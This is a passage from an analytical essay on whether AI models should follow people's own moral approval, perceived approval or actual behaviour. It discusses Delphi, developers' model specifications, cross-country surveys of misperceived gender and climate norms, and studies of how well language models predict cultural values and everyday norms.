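The best-known case is Delphi, a system built mainly by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a language model on 1.7 million moral judgements about everyday situations, drawn from earlier datasets labelled by crowd workers. Delphi classed an act as good, bad or neutral and added a short comment. It called killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a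 child wrong. On examples it had not seen, it gave the expected judgement 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3. The public sent the online version more than four million queries.

The 92.8% figure measures how well Delphi predicted the judgements in its dataset, which mostly reflected American views. Delphi classed eating with the left hand in India as normal, for example, although many people there find it offensive. But its replies to users, such as "It's wrong", read as moral verdicts rather than predictions of what crowd workers would say. The is-ought objection is that the researchers had collected opinions and built a machine that presented them as moral truths.

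Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi is purely descriptive, meaning that it models people's moral judgements, not what people do. They don't claim that people or machines ought to act on its answers, and they hold that such a claim would need further arguments. They also object to the obvious alternative, in which scientists choose moral principles and build them into a machine, because they think scientists shouldn't have that role. They compare their method to the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgements about particular cases and look for the principles behind them.

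This is a fair account of what Delphi predicts, but less so of how it was used. In one experiment, another language model wrote stories a sentence at a time and proposed five candidates for each new sentence. Delphi scored each candidate, together with the story so far, by subtracting the probability that it was morally unacceptable from the probability that it was acceptable. The program normally kept the highest-scoring candidate, so a prediction of crowd workers' judgements determined which sentences went into the story. That may be a good way to write wholesome stories, but someone had to decide that those judgements should guide the stories, which is a claim about what ought to happen.

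### Standards that come with a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible source for the missing premise. It argues that an AI system should be aligned with normative standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than with the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of a population. It also argues that the people the system affects should negotiate and agree on those standards.

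This fits the three requests well. In answering the first, the model acts as a pollster, who should report opinion accurately even if she finds it appalling. In answering the second, it is more like a family friend, who should be frank about the likely reaction but also care how things turn out for the user. In answering the third, it does a personnel officer's job and owes something to the applicants as well as to the manager. These roles explain why the model should use the 80% figure in one reply and set it aside in another.

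But standards for roles are norms too, so a developer can face the same choice again. The standard for a personnel officer could come from what people approve of, what they think others expect of personnel officers, or what personnel officers do. In the invented country, officers may routinely turn married women away because they think everyone expects it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that agreeing to a standard is different from thinking others expect it. Married women would have to be among those who agree, and they would have good reason to reject this standard.

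Even so, the women might not speak up if they thought everyone else was against them, and people with little bargaining power often accept bad terms. A negotiated standard therefore needs some protection for people likely to lose the negotiation.

### Rights as a limit

The usual candidate is a set of rights. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, says that everyone has the right to work and to choose their employment freely. If married women have that right, they don't lose it because their neighbours disapprove or because few wives work. Such a right limits what a model may do with each of the four measures, including actual behaviour, which can look harmless because it is only data.

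The right restricts what a model should recommend or do, not what it should report. If 80% of people disapproved of working wives, the model should report this when the user asks what people think, but it should not help the manager turn that opinion into a ban.

Jiang and colleagues used the Declaration to test Delphi. They combined 38 rights with 213 kinds of people to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted each disagreement as an error. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall, and with 6.1% of those about socio-economic groups such as homeless people. When they changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall figure fell to 0.2%. Some of the original disagreement may therefore have reflected how the world treats poor people rather than a judgment that they deserve fewer rights.

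Jiang and colleagues counted every disagreement as an error, a standard that no number of crowd workers could overturn. They acknowledge the need for such a standard, noting that Rawls, in his later work, held that moral theory must "work from both ends", with principles of justice and people's judgements about cases each correcting the other. To improve Delphi, they asked crowd workers to check its answers to 78,131 of the public's queries, many of them about race, gender and other identities. Retraining on the results cut the error rate to 0.7%. Crowd workers still supplied the new answers, but the researchers' concern for equality had determined which queries they checked.

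Rights leave many questions open. The right to work rules out a ban on hiring wives, but not a company's refusal to open a nursery. People also disagree about which rights exist, and a critic could say that the Declaration is only another record of approval, in this case by the governments that voted for it. Its defenders can reply that the vote explains how it became a UN document, while the case for a right rests on how badly people fare without it. Developers who rely on rights have to make that moral argument.

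### What developers' rules say

OpenAI's Model Spec gives local norms some weight but ranks them below instructions and fixed limits. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following "relevant social and professional norms", and under a new default, models should follow relevant social norms. Users and developers can direct the model within OpenAI's limits, so norms matter most where nobody has given an instruction.

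The new default still requires working out what the norm is. On Bicchieri's definition, the invented country may well have a social norm that wives stay at home, even though most people there reject it. A model would do well to consider this norm when helping the user write a tactful message to her mother-in-law. If it let the same norm shape the hiring policy, it would exclude women because of a mistaken belief about public opinion. Any interpretation of "relevant" has to distinguish between these cases.

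The Spec has directed models to describe local views on moral questions rather than agree with them. In an earlier edition, OpenAI (2025) told its models to describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives, generally without taking a stance, but to say plainly that fundamental rights violations such as slavery are wrong. One example concerned the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer explained why communities value jirgas and noted that some rulings have been criticized on human-rights grounds. The rejected answer said that modern courts should probably replace jirgas. Newsroom America reports that the new edition keeps objectivity as a default. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one based on a guess about what they would like to hear.

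The 2025 edition also had a fairness rule that neither users nor developers could override. A model helping someone make a decision could not discriminate by protected traits "unless legally or contextually required", as with an age limit. Under this rule, it should have refused to write the manager a ban on wives. But if the invented country's law barred married women from certain jobs, discrimination in those jobs would be legally required. The manager might also argue that his customers' disapproval was part of the context, although the example of an age limit suggests that OpenAI meant something narrower.

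The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged, along with the "red lines" on matters such as persecution and mass surveillance. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. A law against hiring wives would be a difficult case.

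*Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), which sets out OpenAI's separate policy on adapting models to a country, describes a localised ChatGPT that the company was piloting with students in Estonia, and says that AI should reflect "cultural norms and values". But localisation in ChatGPT may change only language or tone, not the substance or balance of the facts. A localised ChatGPT in the invented country could address a user as politely as local custom requires, but it could not tell her that most people disapprove of working wives. For questions about opinion, this rules out perceived approval as the target.

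Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. In it, Askell and colleagues set only a few absolute limits, on matters such as weapons that could cause mass casualties. They want Claude to keep its opinions on divisive political questions largely to itself, as a civil servant would. They also want it to act in ways that people with very different outlooks could reasonably accept, so local opinion has some influence on Claude's behaviour but cannot veto it.

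The constitution also bars companies that build products on Claude from using it to discriminate illegally against users. But the women affected by the hiring policy are job applicants who may never use Claude, so protecting them would depend mostly on Claude's general concern for other people.

### Who decides what kind of request it is?

Choosing the target by task works only if someone can tell the tasks apart. A woman who asks "Is it all right for me to take a job?" could be asking about public opinion, the likely consequences, or right and wrong. Depending on the interpretation, the model's answer might be that 80% of people approve, that her in-laws may object, or that she has every right to work. The interpretation affects the answer as much as the choice of survey does, and the answer usually doesn't state which interpretation it is based on.

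She could say which question she means, or a developer could settle it in advance, such as by building an app that only gives legal advice. If neither happens, the model can ask her or answer more than one question. According to Mowshowitz, under the new Spec a model should cover the different readings of an ambiguous request where it can, and ask for clarification as needed. The model could explain in a few sentences what people think, how her in-laws may react and how many wives work, and leave the decision to her.

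If a short reply can include this much, a model in conversation often doesn't need to choose a target. But developers still have to choose one when they score or train a model, because a benchmark usually has one correct answer to each question and a training method has to reward some replies more than others.

A model that acts also has to choose a target. Suppose a manager asks for a shortlist of ten applicants who will "fit in". If the model bases its prediction on current staff, it may leave out every married woman, although nobody asked it about norms. The shortlist decides who gets an interview, even if the manager calls it a forecast. Developers would do better to apply the limits that rights set whenever a model's output affects someone's prospects, however the user words the request.

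A speaker can also state a norm without endorsing it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of a meat-eater who warns a vegetarian friend, "You shouldn't eat that", because the dish contains meat. The meat-eater is applying the friend's standards without sharing them. Similarly, a model can tell a dinner guest in Egypt that he should leave a little food on his plate without endorsing that norm.

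This works when both sides know whose standards are meant. "Wives don't work here" is less clear, because it could be a report or a rule. Similarly, a parent who says "We don't hit people" is partly describing the family and partly giving an order. A model can avoid the ambiguity by specifying whose view it is reporting and how many people hold it, provided it can distinguish what is likely from what should be.

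The choice of facts can also suggest approval. The 2025 Spec treated selective emphasis and omission as ways of steering users. Johnson argues that prompts and benchmarks help shape what they measure, so no description is entirely neutral. She may be right, but a pollster who publishes the 80% figure has not told anyone to approve of working wives, even if the figure changes some readers' minds.

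## How far approval, perception and behaviour differ

The choice of which measure to follow matters only where the measures differ. If people in the invented country guessed correctly that 80% of them approve of married women working, personal approval and perceived approval would give a developer the same target.

How far approval and perception must differ to affect a model depends on how developers use the data. If they compare the model with the whole distribution of answers, any gap will change its score. If they train it on each country's most common answer, as Zhao and colleagues did, a gap matters only when people mistake a majority view for a minority one.

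### Women's work in 60 countries

The widest comparison of personal and perceived approval comes from Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* They added questions to the Gallup World Poll, an international opinion survey, and reached 66,214 people in 60 countries between September 2020 and February 2021. Interviewers asked a random half of respondents whether women should be free to work outside the home. They asked the other half whether government and companies should give women priority when hiring for leadership positions, a form of affirmative action. Each respondent then guessed how many out of 100 men and how many out of 100 women in the country would agree.

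In every country, a majority supported women's freedom to work, from 61% in Pakistan to practically everyone in the United States. Support averaged 91% across countries, but people's guesses averaged about 71%. People underestimated support in all 60 countries, by 7 percentage points in Indonesia and Egypt and by as much as 33 in Tanzania. The average gap was 29 points for men's support and 13 for women's. In Turkey and Tanzania, more than 80% of men supported women's freedom to work, but people believed that most men opposed it.

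A guess of 71% is wrong but still describes a majority, so in a typical country a developer who trains on the most common answer would teach the model that women may work, whichever measure she used. In Turkey or Tanzania, she would teach it opposite things about what men think, depending on the measure.

People underestimate support partly because, where nearly everyone agrees, a wrong guess is almost always too low. In the Netherlands, where support was 99.8%, the average guess would be about ten points too low if one respondent in five said "50" because they had no idea and the rest guessed correctly. In a January 2026 revision of the paper, Bursztyn and colleagues dropped everyone who had guessed exactly 50. The lines they fitted to the remaining answers imply average gaps only two or three points smaller, so guesses of 50 don't explain most of the error.

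### Affirmative action in the same countries

On affirmative action, people underestimated support in 40 countries and overestimated it in 20. The gap was about 30 points in Bolivia and India but −20 in Poland. Bursztyn and colleagues sorted the countries into thirds using a United Nations index of gender equality:

| Countries | Gap for men's support | Gap for women's support |
|---|---|---|
| Least gender-equal third | 26.4 points | 12.2 points |
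| Middle third | 20.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Most gender-equal third | 2.5 points | −13.4 points |

An assistant that followed perceived rather than actual approval would get the majority view wrong in both South Africa and Canada, in opposite directions. More than 90% of South African men supported priority for women, but people thought that only a minority of men did. Fewer than half of Canadian women supported it, but Canadians thought that almost 70% did.

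### Did respondents tell the truth?

If some people claimed to support women's freedom to work because it sounded respectable, the true share would be below 91% and the gap would be smaller than measured. To check, the researchers randomly asked some respondents to guess how many people "will say that they agree" and others how many "will truly agree". Respondents who had overstated their own support would presumably expect others to do the same, and so would guess a lower number when asked who "will truly agree". In almost all countries, the two wordings produced very similar guesses.

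This test is indirect, since a man who hides his view may think he is the only one doing so. Bursztyn and colleagues also have more direct evidence. In an online survey of 1,006 Americans, they compared direct questions with a randomised response technique. Support for affirmative action was 35% with one method and 32% with the other, a difference well within chance. In almost all of the 54 countries with data, the interviewer's sex made no clear difference to the answers. For women's work, they cite a list experiment from Saudi Arabia that gave much the same result as direct questions. This evidence seems enough to trust the broad pattern, though nobody has used such methods to keep respondents' answers secret in Tanzania or Pakistan.

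### Why people misjudge each other

Bursztyn and colleagues test three explanations for why people misjudge what others think. False consensus means that people who hold a view think it is more common than people who hold the opposite view do. In their data, the two groups' estimates differed by about 7 to 15 points. Minority overweighting means overestimating how many people hold the less common view. It could arise because opinion has changed faster than people realise, because journalists give both sides equal time, or because people who are unsure guess near the middle. Gender stereotyping means exaggerating the difference between men's and women's opinions.

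False consensus and minority overweighting pull the average guess in opposite directions, so the researchers could find out which is stronger. They model each person's guess as

guess = s + γv + λ(0.5 − s)

Here s is the true share who approve, v is +1 for someone who approves and −1 for someone who doesn't, γ is the strength of false consensus, and λ is the strength of minority overweighting. Suppose 60% of people approve in one country and 90% in another, and that γ is 0.05. In the first country, approvers guess 65% and opponents guess 55%, which gives an average of 0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 55 = 61%. The other averages follow in the same way:

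| | Average guess where 60% approve | Average guess where 90% approve | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| False consensus only (γ = 0.05) | 61% | 94% | 33/30 = 1.1 |
| Minority overweighting only (λ = 0.4) | 56% | 74% | 18/30 = 0.6 |
| Both | 57% | 78% | 21/30 = 0.7 |

The slope is how much the average guess rises for each extra point of true approval. In general it equals 1 + 2γ − λ, so it falls below 1 when minority overweighting has a larger effect than false consensus. Across the 60 countries, the slope was 0.69 for women's work and 0.25 for affirmative action, so minority overweighting seems to have the larger effect on both questions. The 2026 revision calls this evidence suggestive, because errors in measuring support could also flatten the slope.

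A slope of 0.25 makes it hard to tell countries apart by perceived approval. If support for affirmative action is 40 points higher in one country than in another, the average guesses of that support will typically differ by only about 10 points.

Neither mechanism moves the average guess in a country that is evenly split. But the fitted line for women's work, extended to such a country, gives an average guess of 42% instead of 50%. Something else must be lowering the guesses, probably stereotypes about men. The data imply that people would think women 18 points more supportive of women's work than men, even in a country where both support it equally.

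Stereotyping also helps explain the results for affirmative action. In the most gender-equal countries, where supporters are often a minority, minority overweighting leads people to overestimate support. Stereotyping raises their estimates for women further and lowers their estimates for men, which leaves the estimates for men nearly right. In the least equal countries, where most people support the policy, minority overweighting leads people to underestimate support, and stereotyping lowers their estimates for men further.

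### Neighbours and compatriots

The user in the invented country cares more about her village than about the nation, and people may know their neighbours better than their compatriots. Iversen, Barooah and colleagues, in *Intricate Dawn or Window for Rapid, Transformative Change?*, interviewed a man and a woman in each of 903 households across 50 villages in north-west Bangladesh. Participants said what they thought women in their household should do. They then guessed the most common answer among other men and women in the village, and could earn money for a correct guess.

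Misperceptions were common but small on average. They came more from people assuming that others shared their view (false consensus) than from people overestimating how many held the minority view (minority overweighting). Approval depended heavily on the kind of work. Both men and women strongly supported a woman earning money at home, but support was much lower for selling goods in the market or running a business elsewhere. Responses to the broad statement about "freedom to work" can't show these differences.

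The results contradict the 60-country study less than they might seem to. Bangladesh was among the dozen countries with the smallest gaps in that study too, and guessing the most common answer is easier than guessing a percentage. But the results suggest that some of the error in national surveys comes from asking people about millions of strangers.

Bursztyn and colleagues asked roughly 500 Texans to guess support for affirmative action nationally and in Texas, and found that errors about the two had a correlation of about 0.8. Iversen and colleagues object that regional differences in gender norms are much sharper in a country like India than in the United States. Texas is also much larger than a village, so it seems unwise to assume that a national gap holds in a particular community.

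### Climate action in 125 countries

The Global Climate Change Survey found an even larger gap. In 2021 and 2022, its interviewers asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. According to *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024), 69% said they would, but respondents guessed on average that 43% of others in their country would.

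These figures don't quite measure approval, because willingness to pay is a stated intention and the 43% is a belief about what others intend. In the same survey, 86% said that people in their country should try to fight global warming. Respondents weren't asked how many others would agree with that, so there is no matching figure for perceived approval.

| | Willing to give 1% | Average guess | Gap |
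|---|---|---|---|
| Guinea | 83.6% | 39.3% | 44.3 points |
| Japan | 48.8% | 24.2% | 24.6 points |
| United States | 48.1% | 33.2% | 14.9 points |
| Egypt | 30.5% | 27.4% | 3.1 points |
| World | 68.5% | 42.8% | 25.7 points |

An average gap doesn't establish pluralistic ignorance, but the survey allows a rough check. Only 30% of people thought that at least half of their compatriots were willing. Even if all of them were among the 69% who were willing themselves, about 39% of people were willing but thought that most others weren't. So more than half of the willing wrongly believed they were in a minority.

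Minority overweighting can't explain all of this, because it would lead people to overestimate willingness in the 11 countries where fewer than half of respondents were willing, including Japan, the United States and Egypt. People underestimated it in all 11. They seem to be pessimistic about their compatriots' generosity whether or not most of them are generous. The gap between actual and perceived willingness also tended to be larger in hotter and poorer countries. With temperature held constant, each doubling of income per head was associated with a gap about 2.7 points smaller.

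### Drinking at Princeton

People can also imagine that others are more permissive than they really are. In a set of studies, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller (1993) found that Princeton undergraduates thought their peers were more relaxed about heavy drinking than they were themselves. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs three of these studies to test how well AI agents simulate human participants, describes their designs. In one, 132 students rated their own comfort with campus drinking and the average student's on an 11-point scale. They put themselves at 5.3 and the average student at 7.0. Another study, of 242 students, found the same pattern when it added questions about friends and varied whether students rated themselves or others first.

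Prentice and Miller also followed students over a semester. Men's attitudes moved towards the norm they wrongly thought existed, while women's did not. If this is common, personal approval and perceived approval are not independent targets, because misjudging what others think changes some people's own opinions. A later survey would then find a smaller gap between the two, even though nobody had learned what their peers actually thought. Among 94 students asked about a ban on beer kegs, those who felt out of step with their peers were less willing to act on their views and felt more alienated from the university.

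These were small studies at one university, but American students also misjudge how much their peers drink. Hobart and William Smith Colleges' *Students overestimate alcohol abuse* reports on research with more than 75,000 students at 130 colleges, which found that in most cases students drank much less than their peers thought. Michael Haines, one of the researchers, says that students generalise from the few drinkers who are most visible. These students misjudged how much their peers reported drinking, whereas those in Prentice and Miller's studies misjudged their peers' attitudes. An assistant that relied on students' perceptions could therefore mislead a new student about both what "everyone" on campus thinks and what they do.

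### How society is and how it should be

What people want can differ from what they think others do without anyone being mistaken. The GLOBE project, led by the management scholar Robert House, surveyed about 17,000 middle managers in 62 societies (House, Hanges and colleagues, 2004, *Culture, Leadership, and Organizations*). The managers rated on seven-point scales how their society is and how it should be. For instance, they rated whether followers there are expected to obey their leaders without question, and whether they should be.

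The project combined such items into nine dimensions. On power distance (how unequally a society distributes power), the managers' average rating was 5.17 for how society is and 2.75 for how it should be. A model that aimed for the first number would defer to bosses much more than the managers wanted anyone to.

Across societies, the correlation between "is" and "should be" was negative on seven of the nine dimensions, reaching about −0.6 for uncertainty avoidance, which is reliance on rules and routines to keep life predictable. Swiss managers rated their society at 5.37 on this dimension and wanted 3.16, while Russian managers rated theirs at 2.88 and wanted 5.07. Gender equality was an exception, with a correlation of about +0.3.

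Researchers have argued about what this means ever since. The psychologist Geert Hofstede, in *What did GLOBE really measure?* (2006), complained that the questions were too abstract and too far from managers' daily concerns. The GLOBE researchers replied that others had wrongly assumed that a society's practices simply express its values. In their view, people may also form their wishes in response to what they see around them.

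Maseland and van Hoorn (2009), in *Explaining the negative correlation between values and practices*, suggest that managers were really saying what they wanted more of. Suppose people in two countries all think the ideal level of order is 5, but one country is at 3 and the other at 6. If they treat "should be" as a question about which way to move, people in the first country will ask for more order and people in the second for less. The correlation between values and practices will be negative even though everyone has the same ideal.

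I find this the most persuasive explanation, though it doesn't fit gender equality well, and the questionnaire asked for a level rather than a direction of change. If it is right, a developer who trained a model on the wishes would wrongly conclude that Russians like rules and the Swiss dislike them. The World Values Survey has the same problem in places. Its item on authority, which helps to place countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map, asks whether *greater* respect for authority would be a good thing. Someone who values authority highly could say no because she thinks people in her country already respect it enough.

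The "is" ratings are the impressions of middle managers in three industries, and critics have argued that they partly reflect national stereotypes. GLOBE therefore shows that perceived practice and wishes can be very different, but not whether the perceptions were accurate.

### Approval and conduct

Approval of women working is also much more common than women actually working. In the 60-country data, 46% of working-age respondents, including men, had a job with an employer. Approval and behaviour can differ without anyone being mistaken or insincere, as with the 80% and 30% in the invented country.

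The measures are still related. Bursztyn and colleagues found that women who supported women's freedom to work were 9.5 percentage points more likely to have an employer than women in the same country who opposed it. Women who thought support was more widespread were also more likely to have one, by about 1.3 percentage points for every ten-point increase in their estimate of support. Both relationships weakened but remained when the researchers controlled for the other belief, age, education and marital status. This suggests that a model could predict women's employment better with both kinds of data than with one. It doesn't show that either belief leads women to take jobs, since having a job may make women more supportive of working or introduce them to more people who approve.

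People's stated willingness to fight climate change is also an imperfect guide to what they do. In an American study that *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* used to check its survey question, people who said they would give 1% of their income gave $81 more of a $450 sum to a climate charity than those who said they wouldn't. But the correlations between willingness and what people said they had done in the past year ranged from only 0.21 for avoiding flights to 0.39 for finding alternatives to driving.

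### Where the gaps are large

Some countries have similar gaps on different topics. In Bolivia, people underestimated support for women's work by 32 points, support for affirmative action by 31, and willingness to pay for climate action by 41. In Egypt, the gaps were only 7 points for women's work and 3 for climate, and Zeitoun and colleagues' survey of Egyptians also found personal and perceived approval close on most questions about women's work. Whether an assistant follows actual or perceived approval would therefore matter a great deal in Bolivia but rarely in Egypt, at least on these topics. But in Indonesia the gap was 7 points on women's work and 37 on climate, so a developer can't assume that the gap on one topic will hold for another.

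Laws are an unreliable guide too. The 2026 revision counts how many of five legal protections for working women, such as a ban on employment discrimination, each country has. Among countries with similar levels of gender equality, each extra protection was associated with 2.7 points more support for women's work but only 0.7 points more perceived support, so gaps were larger where the law was more equal. On this question, people's own opinions matched the law better than their guesses about others did. This weakens Chiu and colleagues' defence of perceptions as tending to match a country's institutions.

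Nobody knows how large the gaps are for most topics in the World Values Survey. The big surveys of perceptions asked about two gender policies and one climate donation, not about divorce, homosexuality, religion or how to raise children. Their data on perceptions also come from a single round, so Bursztyn and colleagues can't test their suspicion that people's guesses are out of date. They quote a 2021 review of research on pluralistic ignorance, which noted a "paucity of research outside of North America".

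Some researchers hope that language models can fill in missing data on perceptions. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) report some success with the climate data in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*. But checking such estimates on a new topic still requires asking people.

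## What models answer when asked about each target

Surveys of perceptions cover few topics, so a developer might instead ask a model what share of people in the invented country approve of married women working, what share people think approve, and how many wives have jobs. This would help only if the model's three figures were roughly right and not all much the same. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested parts of this by changing the prompt, without further training the models.

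### Predicting people's own views

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, across 13 countries and seven languages. They asked each question in four ways. The first prompt was just the question in the local language. The second added the user's country, such as "I am from Egypt". The third told the model to answer as if it were from that country, and the fourth asked how it thought someone from that country would answer.

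Only the fourth clearly asks for a prediction. A user who mentions that she is Egyptian may want the usual Egyptian view, or may only be giving some background. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether a model ought to change its answer for her. They measure whether the change brings it closer to what people in her country told the survey:

directional alignment = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

B is the model's answer in English with no country mentioned, R is its answer to one of the four prompts, and H is the distribution of human answers. On questions with ordered options, the distance d measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to match, so an answer two steps away counts as worse than an answer one step away. A positive score means the prompt moved the model's answer closer to the human answers.

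Suppose a model says by default that it is not acceptable for a married woman to have a job, but switches to "acceptable" when asked about the invented country. Its distance from the 80% who approve falls from 0.8 to 0.2, which is the closest a single answer can get to this divided population, so it scores 0.6. If it had said "acceptable" both times, it would score 0, although its answer about the country would be just as good.

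| Model | Local language only | User's country named | Playing a citizen | Predicting a citizen's answer | Distance left after predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 | 0.270 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.291 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 | 0.283 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.293 |

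Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the models, and asking them to play a citizen came second. The prediction prompt still removed only about a fifth of GPT-5.4's original distance from the human data. Using the local language without naming a country made little difference, and moved three of the models slightly further from the human data.

Claude is the exception, scoring 0.018 or 0.019 whether the prompt named the user's country, asked it to play a citizen or asked for a prediction. Its answers changed more as the prompts became more explicit, but the extra changes brought them no closer to the survey on average.

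Claude did better than its score suggests, because its default answers were already closer to the human data than those of the other three models, which left it less room to improve. After the prediction prompt, its answers were about as far from the survey data as those of Gemini, which had the highest score. Gemini gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction prompts, compared with 93% for Claude. When the prompt only named the user's country, Claude's answers were the closest of the four to the survey data.

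The models did best on religion. They also did well on countries whose values differ from those of English-speaking countries in several ways, such as Jordan, Egypt and India. They improved least on Britain, Canada and the United States, where the adjustments needed were small and specific. Qwen's predictions for these three countries were further from the human data than its default answers were. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that models can reproduce large, well-known contrasts between countries better than subtle ones.

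The models also had difficulty predicting answers about trust in institutions, corruption and the fairness of elections. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and missed the unusually high trust that people in China report. The election questions measure what people believe happens in elections, so the models may be worse at predicting people's beliefs about their society than their values. However, these questions also require more knowledge of local politics.

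Answers from Jais, a model built for Arabic, moved further from the human data when it was asked to predict how people in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco would answer, while answers from all four general models moved closer. Jais is much smaller than the general models, so this is not a fair test of whether local training helps.

### Predicting what people think others think

In the invented country, a model that predicts people's own answers perfectly would put approval of working wives at 80%. To give the average guess of 45%, it would also have to predict how far people misjudge each other. Powdthavee and Geiger tested this with the 125-country climate survey. For each country, they asked four models to estimate the average guess of how many people would give 1% of their income to fight global warming.

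The first version gave the models only the country's name. Another added the share of people there who had said they would give the money. A version with full data also included facts such as average age, income and temperature.

| Model | Average error, name only | Average error, actual willingness added | Average gap predicted from full data | Correlation with true gaps, full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
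| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 points | 5.4 points | 27.3 points | 0.77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 points | 5.4 points | 24.0 points | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 points | 13.8 points | 15.4 points | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 points | 14.9 points | 14.2 points | 0.15 |

With every country weighted equally, the true gap was 28.7 points. Claude and Llama predicted gaps close to that, while GPT and Gemini predicted gaps about half as large.

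When the researchers supplied actual willingness, Claude and Llama became more accurate, but GPT and Gemini became less accurate because they kept their estimates too close to the figure they were given. The standardised coefficient relating a country's willingness to its average guess is 0.79 in the human data but about 0.95 in GPT's and Gemini's estimates. If such a model were told that 80% of people in the invented country approve of working wives, it might estimate the average guess at 65% when the correct figure is 45%, so its estimate of perceived approval would be closer to personal approval.

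The correlations in the table somewhat overstate the models' accuracy. The models received actual willingness, one of the two figures that make up the gap, and gaps tend to be larger where willingness is higher. A model that guessed 43% for the other figure in every country would therefore probably get a positive correlation too. The errors in percentage points are a better guide because they measure only the figure the model had to estimate.

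On countries held back for testing, a statistical regression had an average error of 4.8 points, about the same as the 4.6 points of the best model, Claude. But the regression had learned from people's real guesses in the other countries. Claude needed no such data, so a language model is most attractive on topics where nobody has surveyed those guesses.

It is less clear that the models have much knowledge of particular countries. When one country's data was paired with another country's name, the models' errors hardly changed. Powdthavee and Geiger, who ran this test, take the result as evidence that the models reasoned from the data and did not recall the survey's results, though they can't rule out some recall. The result also suggests that, once the models had the data, they made little use of any knowledge of the country.

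All four models made larger errors in poorer countries and in those where fewer people use the internet. Income per head accounted for 11% to 27% of the variation in error, depending on the model. A developer would therefore get the least reliable estimates for countries where models have less text to learn from, which often have few surveys as well.

Powdthavee and Geiger also tested the models on 24 questions about American climate policies, such as a carbon tax. Llama's average error was 3.7 points, Claude's 8.3 and GPT's 17.0, while Gemini gave no estimates, probably because of a safety filter. The models were small or already ageing at the time. The topic also favoured them, because people in every country underestimated each other's willingness, so a model could do fairly well by always guessing low.

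### Judging what is appropriate

Models are very good at predicting how appropriate people in a single country find everyday behavior. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. They had 555 Americans rate how appropriate some of these were, and asked models to estimate each scenario's average rating. The estimates explained from 82% (Claude Sonnet 4) to 91% (GPT-5) of the variation in the averages. Every model was closer to the average than at least 96% of the participants were.

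That comparison is a little unfair to the participants. Researchers asked them to rate how appropriate each act was, not to predict the average rating, so a participant with unusual opinions counts as inaccurate even if she could have predicted the average. Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness are reporting a shared norm more than a personal preference. If so, the participants were attempting the same task as the models. But the ratings may mix personal and perceived approval, as those in the Global Study of Everyday Norms probably do.

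The models also tended to make the same mistakes. Three of the four badly underestimated how appropriate participants found reading in church, perhaps because the models interpreted this as reading a novel during the service, while the participants thought of hymns and scripture.

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, extended the test to the 90 societies and 150 scenarios of the Global Study of Everyday Norms. They used GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each scenario they calculated

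compression = spread of the model's estimates across societies / spread of the survey averages across societies

with the standard deviation as the measure of spread. A value of 1 would mean that the model's societies differ as much as the real ones do. The four models scored between 0.43 and 0.49, so they shrank the differences between societies to less than half their measured size.

The models were also poor at identifying which societies are stricter. For the average scenario, the correlation across societies between a model's estimates and the survey averages was between 0.23 and 0.33. Some of the shortfall comes from noise in the survey averages, which were typically based on only 54 ratings, but correcting for this raised the correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

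These results are compatible with the American ones because the two studies compare different things. Strimling and colleagues checked whether a model can rank scenarios within one country, for example by rating singing at a party above singing at a funeral. Most societies agree on that ranking. In the 90-society study, the models' estimates also correlated with the survey at 0.83 to 0.87 within the average society. A model that gave American ratings for every country would do well on such a test, but its ratings would show no difference between Japan and Brazil.

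How well the models did depended on the behaviour. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. In general, the models did better where participants said that people who disapproved would find the behaviour vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about how societies differ on such behaviours.

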